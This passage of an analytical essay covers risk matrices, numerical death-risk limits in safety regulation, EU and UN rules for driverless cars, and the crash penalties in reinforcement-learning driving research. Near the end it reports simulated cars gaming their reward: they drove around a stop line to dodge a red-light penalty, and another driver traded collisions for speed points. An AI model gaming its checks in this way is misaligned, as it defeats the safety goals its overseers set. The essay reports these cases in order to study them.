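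Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such errors follow from the mathematics of risk matrices. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. Suppose risk is probability multiplied by impact, and we plot impact along the bottom of a graph and probability up the side. Points with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a rarer accident has to be worse to be equally risky. The borders of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow this curve. If a red (high-risk) cell shares an edge with a green (low-risk) cell, the curve through the middle of that edge leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones.

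Cox therefore asks only that every risk in the top class (red) be larger than every risk in the bottom class (green). He also asks that small increases in probability and impact not move a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks get equal ratings as far as possible in the red and green classes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix satisfies all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow.

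The IEC example fails even the first condition, because "several deaths" has no upper limit. A hazard with a 0.9 in 10 million chance a year of killing 2,000 people is acceptable, while one with a 1.1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing a single person is unacceptable. Yet the acceptable hazard causes more expected deaths (1.8 per 10,000 years, compared with 1.1). A single car could hardly kill 2,000 people, but a software fault shared by a whole fleet might.

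Matrices do worst when the more frequent accidents are the milder ones. Suppose we score probability and impact from 0 to 1, and rate a hazard "low" if both scores are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is 0.5 or more. Suppose also that each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 has a risk (probability times impact) of 0.14 and is rated low. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 has a risk of 0.065 and is rated medium. Every medium hazard in this group is less risky than every low one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, where tossing a coin would rank the hazards better.

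Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, found errors in practice too. Most of the papers it examined used logically inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematics but think it leaves out how people use matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix helps workshop participants stay on track, prioritise consistently and discuss risks properly, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Elsewhere, he compares testing a poorly defined matrix without its inputs to measuring a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

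In a comment on the Eight to Late article, Glen Alleman describes the crewed spaceflight programme he works on, where engineers define the five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms for each type of risk, and a board then reviews the information. He also objects that multiplying two single numbers is wrong because probability and impact are uncertain quantities with their own distributions. The article's author agrees, but replies that many people use the simple formula and that Cox's results apply to them.

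Other researchers want to repair or replace risk matrices. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to generate public warnings from probabilistic forecasts, so that forecasters can objectively check how well the warnings perform. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for using numerical scales and probability distributions throughout.

Talbot's defence is reasonable for a meeting, where somebody can object that a rating looks wrong, but it doesn't help a car that has to decide in a fraction of a second. To find the right cell, the car's software would need to estimate the probability of an accident and the number of deaths. It could use those two estimates to calculate the expected deaths directly, and replacing them with a class would only lose information.

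### Deriving a car's risk aversion from the matrix

In Lopez-Miguel's approach, designers use the matrix once, to choose a number. The car then uses that number in an expected utility calculation, rather than looking up a cell at every light.

The model gives a trip of *x* minutes a utility of 1/*x*. Suppose a trip takes 50 minutes without stopping and the light stays red for one minute. If the car crashes, it never arrives, so the trip takes infinitely long and has a utility of zero. With a probability *p* of a crash:

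- utility of stopping = 1/51
- utility of going = (1 − *p*)/50

The car goes whenever *p* is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Lopez-Miguel introduces the infinite trip to penalize the car as much as possible, but in a crash the car loses only the 1/50 it would have gained by arriving.

To make the car more careful, Lopez-Miguel adds a health term, −*Mp*, where *M* is the risk aversion factor. *M* also replaces infinity as the length of a trip that ends in a crash. The utility of going is then:

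(1 − *p*)/50 + *p*/*M* − *Mp*

Setting this equal to 1/51 gives the factor at which the car is indifferent between stopping and going:

*M* − 1/*M* = 1/(50 × 51 × *p*) − 1/50

Lopez-Miguel uses the matrix to set *p*. He classes running red lights as a frequent hazard that can kill one person, which is unacceptable. To move it into the "remote" row, where it would be tolerable, he chooses a limit of 5 in a million. The right-hand side is then 78.41, so *M* has to be about 78.4.

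Lopez-Miguel acknowledges the limits of the example, which uses no real data. He also warns that the danger depends on what other cars do. If many cars ran red lights, crossing on green would become riskier, and eventually every car might go on red and stop on green. A more immediate gap is that the health term covers only the occupants of cars, which leaves out the cyclist at the light.

### A death cost under another name

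*M* works as a death cost, although Lopez-Miguel calls it a measure of risk aversion. The model multiplies *M* by the probability of a crash and ranks options by expected utility, so doubling *M* roughly halves the risk that the car accepts. *M* adds no aversion to spread or to bad tails. Like any other death cost, it can't keep the car in its lane in the lane-change case, however high it is. The model also counts crashes rather than deaths, so it leaves out the fact that changing lanes could kill two people.

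The model does contain an attitude to spread, but it concerns travel time, and it favours gambling. A car using the model would choose an even chance of a 10-minute or a 90-minute trip (expected utility 0.056) over a certain 50-minute trip (utility 0.02), although both take the same time on average.

The size of *M* is also hard to interpret because it serves as both a number of minutes and a penalty. If an engineer copied 78.4 into software that measured time in seconds, the car would accept only about a sixtieth of the intended risk. The accepted probability is easier to judge. If every crash kills one person, accepting a 5-in-a-million chance of a crash to save a minute implies a cost of about $73,000 per death at the federal value of time, compared with the official $13.7 million.

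### Shorter trips, bigger risks

With *M* fixed at 78.4, the risk that the car accepts to avoid the same one-minute wait depends on the length of the trip:

| Length of trip without stopping | Accepted crashes per million crossings | Compared with a 50-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 424 | 85 times |
| 10 minutes | 116 | 23 times |
| 20 minutes | 30 | 6 times |
| 50 minutes | 5 | the same |
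| 100 minutes | 1.3 | a quarter |

This happens because the utility of a trip is 1 divided by its length. Avoiding a minute's delay raises the utility by 1/10 − 1/11, or 0.0091, on a 10-minute trip, but by only 0.0004 on a 50-minute trip. The minute is a larger share of the shorter trip, but the passenger's delay and the possible deaths at the crossing are the same on both trips.

If the software used the time remaining instead of the length of the whole trip, the car would take greater risks as it approached its destination. One minute from home, it would accept about a 1 in 160 chance of a crash to avoid a one-minute wait.

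Designers could recalculate *M* for every trip. A 10-minute trip would need a factor of about 1,818 to keep the limit at 5 in a million. But then the car would always stop when the risk was above 5 in a million and go when it was below, so the designers could program that limit and leave out *M*. A constant cost per minute would also remove the problem and still let the car accept more risk when the wait was longer.

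### Per crossing and per year

The limit of 5 in a million applies to one crossing, but the usual version of the matrix gives frequencies per year. If a car made ten such crossings a day, each at exactly the limit, its probability of crashing at least once in a year would be 1.8%. If each crash could kill one person, that risk would be unacceptable under the matrix, because 1.8% a year is far inside the "frequent" row. A million cars that each made one such crossing a day would have about five crashes a day between them.

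Lopez-Miguel reaches the limit by using the same number for two different quantities. He first imagines a graph showing how dangerous different crossings are, weighted towards the most dangerous ones, and proposes leaving out 5 in a million of its area. He then uses 5 in a million as the probability of a crash at a single crossing. If a city had a few very dangerous crossings, the crash probability at the edge of the excluded area could be well above 5 in a million.

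To keep the yearly risk at 5 in a million with ten crossings a day, the limit for each crossing would have to be about 1.4 in a billion, and *M* would have to be about 286,000. That limit per crossing is about a twentieth of the probability of death that the federal values for time and life would allow. These figures also depend on whether the yearly limit applies to one car or to the whole fleet. If it applied to a fleet of a million cars, the limit per crossing would be a million times lower.

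Meeting a correctly converted limit would still not be enough to justify going, because the matrix allows a risk in the tolerable class to remain only if reducing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. At a 5 in a million chance of killing someone, waiting prevents an expected loss of $68.50 at the federal value of a statistical life and costs the passenger 36 cents' worth of time, so the car should wait under the standard's own test.

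## Numerical limits in safety regulation

Some regulators publish a tolerability threshold, which is a maximum risk of death per person, per hour or per year. Most of these thresholds are guidance rather than law. For driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives a number only as an example in a footnote.

### Factories, aircraft, drones and rockets

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the thresholds used by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The HSE normally considers an industrial risk unacceptable if a worker's chance of dying from it in a year is more than 1 in 1,000, or more than 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It calls a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". These thresholds developed from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s.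 The limit for workers reflects death rates in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and the limit for the public is a tenth of that.

The average American's risk of dying on the road in 2024, about 11.5 in 100,000, would exceed HSE's limit for the public, as would the night watchman's yearly risk of 1 in 100 in the earlier example.

The law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when it is already below the upper limit in HSE's bands, which are not legally binding. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE suggested at the Sizewell inquiry that a precaution for workers might be worth taking even if it cost up to three times its benefit. For members of the public, the suggested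 limit was twice the benefit at low risk and ten times at high risk.

In the red-light example, this duty would in effect multiply the death cost by two to ten. HSE leaves most driving to traffic law, but a robotaxi company could easily apply the same test.

The limit for large aircraft is much smaller and is set per flight hour. Any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which American and European regulators interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion. Engineers derived this number from accident records. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from the aircraft's own systems, so the engineers set a limit of one in 10 million for all such failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. Manufacturers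 must meet the "extremely improbable" requirement, but the number is only guidance.

For riskier drone flights, many operators use SORA, a method written by a group of national aviation authorities. Its target is at most one death on the ground per million flight hours, which is meant to match the safety of crewed aviation. The expected death rate is how often the drone loses control, multiplied by the number of people per square metre and the area in which a crash would kill. Suppose a crash would kill anyone in an area of 10 square metres, and the drone flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre. Each crash then kills 0.01 people on average, so the drone may lose control at most once every 10,000 hours. European regulators accept SORA as one way to comply, but operators can propose another.

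The Federal Aviation Administration's licensing rule, adopted in 2020, sets binding limits on the risk from American rocket launches. Each launch may cause at most 0.0001 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public, and may expose any one person to at most a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The limits come from military test ranges, which aimed to make rockets no more dangerous to people below than aeroplanes flying overhead. Because the limits apply to each launch separately, the yearly risk can grow without breaking the rule. Someone exposed to the maximum from 100 launches in a year would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of death or serious injury.

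| Threshold | Number | Unit | Origin | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 | one person's death, per year | the most dangerous ordinary jobs | no |
| HSE, public | 1 in 10,000 | one person's death, per year | a tenth of the limit for workers | no |
| Large aircraft | 1 in a billion | each catastrophic failure, per flight hour | accident record, divided by 100 | only the wording |
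| Drones (SORA) | 1 in a million | deaths on the ground, per flight hour | comparison with crewed aviation | no |
| US rocket launches | 1 in 10,000 | expected deaths and serious injuries, per launch | military test ranges | yes |
| EU driverless vehicles | 1 in 10 million | deaths, per hour of operation | European accident data | no |

### The European footnote

The EU regulation requires each manufacturer to define its own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. The footnote to "accident data" suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, "could be considered" when these vehicles enter the market. This figure is based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can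 show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This comparison is legally binding, unlike the footnote.

Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the footnote "merely one example" in their official guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. They explain that the footnote counts deaths of anyone involved in the accident per hour of vehicle operation, and that manufacturers could count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead. They also suggest human services for comparison: taxis for robotaxis, trucks for driverless freight between hubs, and ordinary parking for automated valet parking. If no truly comparable data exist, manufacturers don't have to substitute other data.

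An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), proposed a very different limit of at most 10⁻⁹ hazardous errors per hour. It derived this from "minimum endogenous mortality", a railway engineering principle that starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, older children, at about 2 in 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is probably where the draft's figure came from.

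The final figure in the footnote is a hundred times larger than the draft's, but it limits deaths, whereas the draft limited hazardous errors, many of which kill nobody. If one in ten caused a death, the draft would have allowed only 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, a thousandth of the final figure.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that regulators, rather than manufacturers, should set the criteria, and that manufacturers should show that they comply. It also wanted the criteria to cover serious injuries, require more safety than current services provide and become stricter over time. The final regulation still leaves the criteria to manufacturers. In their guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues say only that tightening the criteria over time "may be good practice".

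In March 2026, the European Commission amended the regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which changes the first three articles and the third annex and adds a fifth annex on automated valet parking. The footnote remains because it is in the second annex, which the amendment doesn't change. The new annex requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, at no more than 30 km/h. It gives no probability, but for valet parking the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, which is closer to what ETSC wanted.

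Other requirements in the regulation would rule out some settings. A car has to obey traffic rules, so it can't run a red light, however heavily it weighs a death. It can't weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics or give people outside the vehicle less protection than those inside. It also has to give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". This presumably doesn't mean absolute priority, because the car would then hardly ever move.

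### Deaths per hour and deaths per mile

Dividing 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour by a vehicle's average speed gives the number of deaths it allows per mile.

| Average speed | Deaths allowed per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 10 mph, a slow shuttle | 1.0 |
| 20 mph | 0.50 |
| 31 mph, the average American driver | 0.32 |
| 60 mph, a motorway truck | 0.17 |

American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, about 3.4 times the European figure at 31 mph. Britain had about 1,620 road deaths in 2023 over some 334 billion vehicle miles, or 0.49 per 100 million. At the same speed, the European figure is only about a third lower than the British rate.

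A slow shuttle could meet the hourly figure and still kill about twice as many people per mile as the average British vehicle. Waiting at lights also counts as operation, so a robotaxi that stands still for half its day can meet the figure while being twice as dangerous in motion as one that never stops. A limit per mile or per trip would avoid this problem.

The footnote's limit allows few risks like the one at the red light. At the federal values for time and life, the car accepts a 2.7 in 100 million chance of a death to save a minute. Four such chances in an hour would use up the allowance, leaving none for the risks of ordinary driving.

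Averages are also a lenient benchmark, because they include drunk and reckless drivers. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. Without those deaths, the American death rate would be about 0.8 per 100 million miles, assuming the same mileage. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that people in fatal accidents don't represent competent and careful drivers, and tell manufacturers to explain how they allowed for this.

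### Rules without a number

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, neither of which sets a general limit on deaths. The central principle of the January draft was that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the same standard in the adopted version.

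Manufacturers have to argue that they meet it in a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". According to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on safety cases, audited safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

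The two sets of rules have different legal effects. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, covers countries that approve vehicles before sale. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

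The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), proposed in May, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase "competent and careful driver", and accepts more than one approach. Manufacturers could compare the car with a reference driver. If a model driver with a realistic reaction time would have avoided a crash, the car has to avoid it too. They could also check whether the car behaves as a careful driver would, for example by slowing down near a school. Neither approach needs a probability of death. Further guidance from GRVA (2026), the UN working party that drafted the rules, was on the forum's agenda in November.

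Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with these vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport began work on the principles with a call for evidence in June 2025.

The second aim concerns total harm, and a vehicle can meet the first aim without meeting this one. Suppose robotaxis that kill 0.3 people per 100 million miles replace a billion miles of human driving, which would have killed about five people at the British average. The robotaxis are safer per mile, but if cheap rides double the distance travelled, they kill six people. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a similar test in 2017, saying that automated systems should be approved only if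 they promise to reduce harm compared with human drivers.

Total harm can also fall while some people become less safe. A fleet that saved 100 passengers a year but killed 20 more pedestrians would pass a test of total harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds a related gap in the EU regulation and in UN Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping. Both use human driving as the baseline, but neither makes clear how to handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

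The EU regulation contains one protection against such trades. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a requirement from the regulation's third annex that applies the comparison with manual driving both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A car that is less safe than human drivers at pedestrian crossings therefore can't make up for it by being much safer than them on motorways. This still doesn't fully protect pedestrians, since a single scenario can also include several groups of people.

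Rules without numbers have a practical advantage, because a number taken from old accident data soon goes out of date. But when the regulator doesn't set a benchmark for acceptable risk, the manufacturer has to choose one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists several principles for deciding which risks to accept, including minimum endogenous mortality, reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, being at least as good as existing systems, and achieving a net reduction in risk. It notes that all of them are quantitative and need a benchmark.

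### Frequency-number lines

Limits on expected deaths treat ten accidents that kill one person each the same as one accident that kills ten. Regulators who care about the difference often use a frequency-number line, or F-N line. For each number of deaths *N*, an engineer plots how often accidents kill *N* or more people. The regulator draws a sloping line on the same graph, and the system fails the test if its curve rises above the line anywhere.

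HSE gives one point for such a line: an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. A common way to extend this is to make the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths:

permitted frequency of *N* or more deaths = 0.01/*N* per year

A limit of 0.01/*N* per year on accidents that kill *N* or more people allows one fatal accident a century, and one per thousand years that kills ten or more. Dutch guidance for industrial sites used a steeper line, 0.001/*N*², which requires accidents with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer.

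Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that using these lines can lead to inconsistent and unreasonable decisions, because the judgement depends only on the most extreme point of a system's F-N curve.

Suppose plant A has only one kind of accident, which kills ten people and happens 1.1 times per thousand years. It fails, because the limit is once per thousand years. Plant B has accidents of every size from one death to a thousand, and its curve lies exactly on the line, so it passes. Plant A causes 0.011 deaths a year on average and plant B about 0.075, nearly seven times as many. Aversion to catastrophes can't justify passing plant B and failing plant A, since plant B's worst accident kills a thousand people and plant A's kills ten.

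The line also breaks the sure-thing principle. Suppose plant C has 1.1 accidents a century, each killing one person, so it fails too. A planner proposes to toss a coin to decide whether to build A or C. Before the toss, the expected frequency is about 0.6 a century for fatal accidents and 0.55 per thousand years for accidents with ten deaths. Both are below the line, so the coin toss is tolerable even though neither plant is.

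Evans and Verlander recommended assigning a disutility to each number of deaths and comparing the expected disutilities. The exponential penalty is one way to assign the disutilities. The method would rank plant A above plant B whenever each additional death counts for at least as much as the one before.

An F-N line still helps a regulator spot hazards that need a closer look, but I wouldn't build one into a machine. A regulator would also have to redraw it for a fleet. The million cars that each run one red light a day kill about ten people a year, a thousand times the limit for a single industrial site, only because there are a million of them.

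### From an hourly limit to one manoeuvre

A car's hourly risk limit isn't enough to determine whether it should make a particular turn, because the regulations don't specify how much of the hour's risk that turn may use.

The EU regulation does have rules for single manoeuvres, but they are mostly in seconds and metres. When a car turns across traffic that has priority, the oncoming vehicle must be at least a minimum time away. The 2021 draft calculates this time as

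*v*/(2 × 3 m/s²) + 1.5 seconds

where *v* is the oncoming vehicle's speed. The final rule keeps the same braking and reaction figures. At 50 km/h the gap comes to 3.8 seconds. This is easy to program and test, but it doesn't show how likely a crash is when the gap is exactly 3.8 seconds, or what happens if the sensors miss a motorcycle.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) combines prescriptive rules with a risk threshold. A car that breaks a prescriptive rule in testing fails immediately. If it breaks none, the assessors estimate its risk from the remaining tests and compare it with a tolerability threshold. These criteria apply to the finished car and don't set a risk limit for the planning software's individual decisions.

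Ciuffo and colleagues describe ways to connect an overall limit to individual scenarios. Manufacturers can simulate many scenarios and weight each by how often it occurs on the road. They can also replay recorded trips with new software. The guidance warns that simply adding up the leftover risks can mislead, because the dangerous cases mostly arise in rare conditions.

A third method splits one failure into several that have to happen together. Suppose a car is allowed to miss a cyclist at most once in 100 million hours. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours of driving without a miss. But if the car misses a cyclist only when its camera and radar both fail, each could fail once in 10,000 hours, and about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure would be enough for each. This works only if the failures are independent. If just 1% of the camera's failures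 come from conditions that also make the radar fail, the two fail together about once in a million hours, which is a hundred times the allowed rate.

These methods help a manufacturer check whether its car meets the limit, but they don't determine which risks the car should take. Aviation divided its risk budget equally among 100 failures, which is reasonable when nobody gains anything from a failure. Manoeuvres are different because some save much more time than others for the same risk.

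Suppose the manufacturer starts with the footnote's budget of 100 deaths per billion hours and sets aside 60 for hardware faults, cyberattacks and crashes that no decision by the car could prevent. That leaves 40 for choices where the car can save time by accepting more danger. The figures below are invented.

| Choice | Times per hour | Time saved each time | Added chance of a death each time | Seconds saved per one-in-a-billion chance |
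|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn through a tighter gap | 4 | 15 seconds | 3 in a billion | 5 |
| Change lanes to pass a slow vehicle | 10 | 6 seconds | 2 in a billion | 3 |
| Pass parked cars without slowing down | 20 | 2 seconds | 1 in a billion | 2 |

Splitting the risk budget equally allows each of the 34 choices a risk of about 1.2 in a billion. Only passing parked cars fits within this limit, so the car saves 40 seconds an hour and uses half its budget. The risks it takes are also the ones that save the least time for the danger they add.

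A better method starts with the choices that save the most time per unit of risk. All the turns use 12 of the 40 and all the lane changes use 20, which leaves enough for eight of the parked-car passes. The car now saves 136 seconds an hour, more than three times as much as before, within the same hourly limit.

This method amounts to setting a death cost. The last choices the car accepts save two seconds for each one-in-a-billion chance of a death, so the car is trading about two billion seconds for one expected death. At $21.80 an hour, that is about $12 million. In general, if the car makes choice *i* with frequency *nᵢ* and added risk *pᵢ*, the budget *B* requires

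*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + … ≤ *B*

and the most time-saving way to meet it is to apply one exchange rate between time and risk to every choice. A smaller budget means a higher death cost.

The designers could also start from the official death cost of $13.7 million. The car would then take a one-in-a-billion chance of death only if doing so saved about 2.3 seconds. It would make the turns and lane changes but slow down for every parked car, using 32 of the 40 such chances it is allowed. The European footnote wouldn't require this extra caution, but Britain's duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would. If the designers doubled the death cost to allow for gross disproportion, the car would still make the turns but not the lane changes.

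The example also assumes an average hour. A robotaxi in a busy city centre might turn across traffic 12 times an hour instead of four. With the official death cost, its turns and lane changes would add 56 per billion, well over the budget. If the limit applies to the fleet as a whole, lower risk in quieter suburbs can offset this, but people in the city centre bear more of the risk. If it applies to every car in every hour, the robotaxi has to become more cautious as the hour goes on, and a pedestrian's safety depends on how many turns it has already made.

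The EU's requirement for each scenario restricts these trades further. If the tighter turns make the car more dangerous than a human driver in that scenario, the manufacturer has to give them up, even if the fleet's death rate is far below 10⁻⁷ per hour. How much this protects people depends on how broadly the manufacturer defines a scenario. "Turning across traffic" could include thousands of easy turns on empty roads, which would hide the risk of the few made in front of a cyclist.

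## Tests of planning software: the risks its settings accept

None of these regulations specifies the numerical settings in a car's planning software. But researchers can take those settings from published designs and calculate how much risk a car would accept if it followed them exactly. They can also change one setting at a time in a simulator and count the crashes.

### Driving or staying parked

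Many experimental cars learn to drive by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulator, and a reward function adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions. Over time, the software adopts the behaviour that earns the most points on average. The reward function therefore plays the same role as a death cost, although it usually counts crashes rather than deaths.

In 2021, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on machines that learn to drive, nine of which gave enough detail to test the reward function. They compared the scores for a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher. This can happen when the points for half a trip outweigh the penalty for crashing.

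Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which each function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. The continuity axiom guarantees that there is such a rate. If *q* is the chance that a trip ends in a crash halfway, the function is indifferent when

(1 − *q*) × score for arriving + *q* × score for crashing = score for staying parked

Suppose a 10 km trip scores 100 if the car arrives and −900 if it crashes 5 km in, and staying parked scores zero. Then *q* is 10%, or nine successful trips for every crash. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected score at one crash every 95 km. At any lower crash rate, driving has the higher expected score.

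For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the normal rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine functions would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers.

One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-world standards. The test also measures only how much crash risk a reward function permits. A car trained with a small crash penalty may still crash rarely if it loses little time by avoiding crashes.

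### Why the penalties were so low

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose weights, watched the software learn, and changed the weights until they liked how it drove. The final penalty for a crash then depends on the learning algorithm and the length of the trials, and nobody has to decide how bad a crash is.

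Low penalties have a reasonable defence. A system early in training that crashes on half its trips gains from driving only if the penalty for a crash is smaller than the reward for arriving. With a realistic penalty, it would learn to keep the car still and so never learn to drive better.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with software that already drives fairly well. They can also begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The defence therefore justifies a low penalty early in training, but not in the finished car.

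A simulated highway driver in *BXRL* (2026) shows why the final value matters. The software first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane. Later it sped up and hit more cars, because the extra speed earned more points than the collisions lost. Its excessive early caution disappeared without intervention, but its behavior then settled at the trade-off set by its reward function.

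Randomising the penalties may avoid the problem. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single neural network to control all the traffic in a simulated world. Each car had its own randomly chosen penalty weights, which the network could see, so some cars drove cautiously and others were likely to run red lights. The network learned from all of them, so what it learned from the reckless cars could presumably improve how it drove the cautious ones.

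After training, the researchers could change the weights without retraining the network. With settings that put safety first, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the comparison favours the software, because the simulated cars didn't have to recognise anything through a camera and every car around them also had the safety-first settings.

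### Reward functions since 2021

Researchers still often set crash penalties by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that no existing standard defines safety in a way that designers could use for a reward function.

Three more recent papers give enough numbers for a rough version of the indifference test. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a car to cross junctions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) has separate penalties for hitting vehicles and for hitting pedestrians or cyclists. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) defines several driving styles, with a crash penalty that rises with speed. The table counts only the points for arriving and crashing, so a parked car scores zero.

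| Simulated driver | Arriving | Crashing | Accepted chance of a crash per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing junctions | 100 | −50 | 67% |
| City driving, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 71% |
| City driving, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 63% |
| "Normal" style, crash at 9 m/s | 1 | −3.9 | 20% |
| "Aggressive" style, crash at 9 m/s | 1 | −1.2 | 45% |

All three functions include smaller rewards and penalties along the way, which would change these figures somewhat. The city driver also has a separate control on rare risks, so it may be more careful than its reward function alone would make it. Still, nobody would accept a 63% chance of hitting a pedestrian on each trip, so the numbers make sense only as aids to learning.

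In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they eventually hope to use the software. At their strictest setting, a car loses 2 points for a crash at 36 km/h and gains 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches on the route. A crash is therefore as bad as missing eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, plus whatever points the car would have earned afterwards. At the federal values for time and life, a death is as bad as 38 million one-minute delays.

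Some of these cars also ran red lights without being penalised. The simulator penalised them for crossing a stop line that covered only their own side of the road, so they swung into the oncoming lane and drove around it. In a sample of 110 red-light violations, about 16% were of this kind. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. A higher penalty would not have stopped the cars that drove around the line, because they never triggered it.

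Other researchers have tried to improve on a single hand-set penalty. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or obstacles, so the car loses points before it hits anything. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learns the weights from preferences instead of tuning them. In a racing task, its method gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 for an aggressive style and zero for a timid one, and the timid cars finished in worse places. Knox and colleagues warn that there is no obvious way to check a learned reward function unless you already know the right one.

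### Changing one setting at a time

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* measures the effect of individual settings. The researchers took the "normal" driver, changed one number, and tested the modified driver in a set of difficult traffic scenarios. The last column gives the time needed to travel a kilometre at the average speed.

| Setting | Scenarios with an at-fault collision | Average speed | Time per km |
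|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driver | 3.7% | 8.95 m/s | 112 seconds |
| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 m/s | 109 seconds |
| No penalty for closing in on the car ahead | 4.8% | 9.69 m/s | 103 seconds |
| Speed limit cut from 20 to 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 m/s | 149 seconds |

Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised collisions by only about a third and saved less than three seconds per kilometre. One reason the effects were small is that the researchers didn't change the part of the penalty that depends on speed. At 9 m/s, the whole penalty therefore fell only to about a third of its original size, from 3.9 to 1.2. If the set contains a thousand scenarios, as its name suggests, the increase is only 12 collisions, and some of that could be chance.

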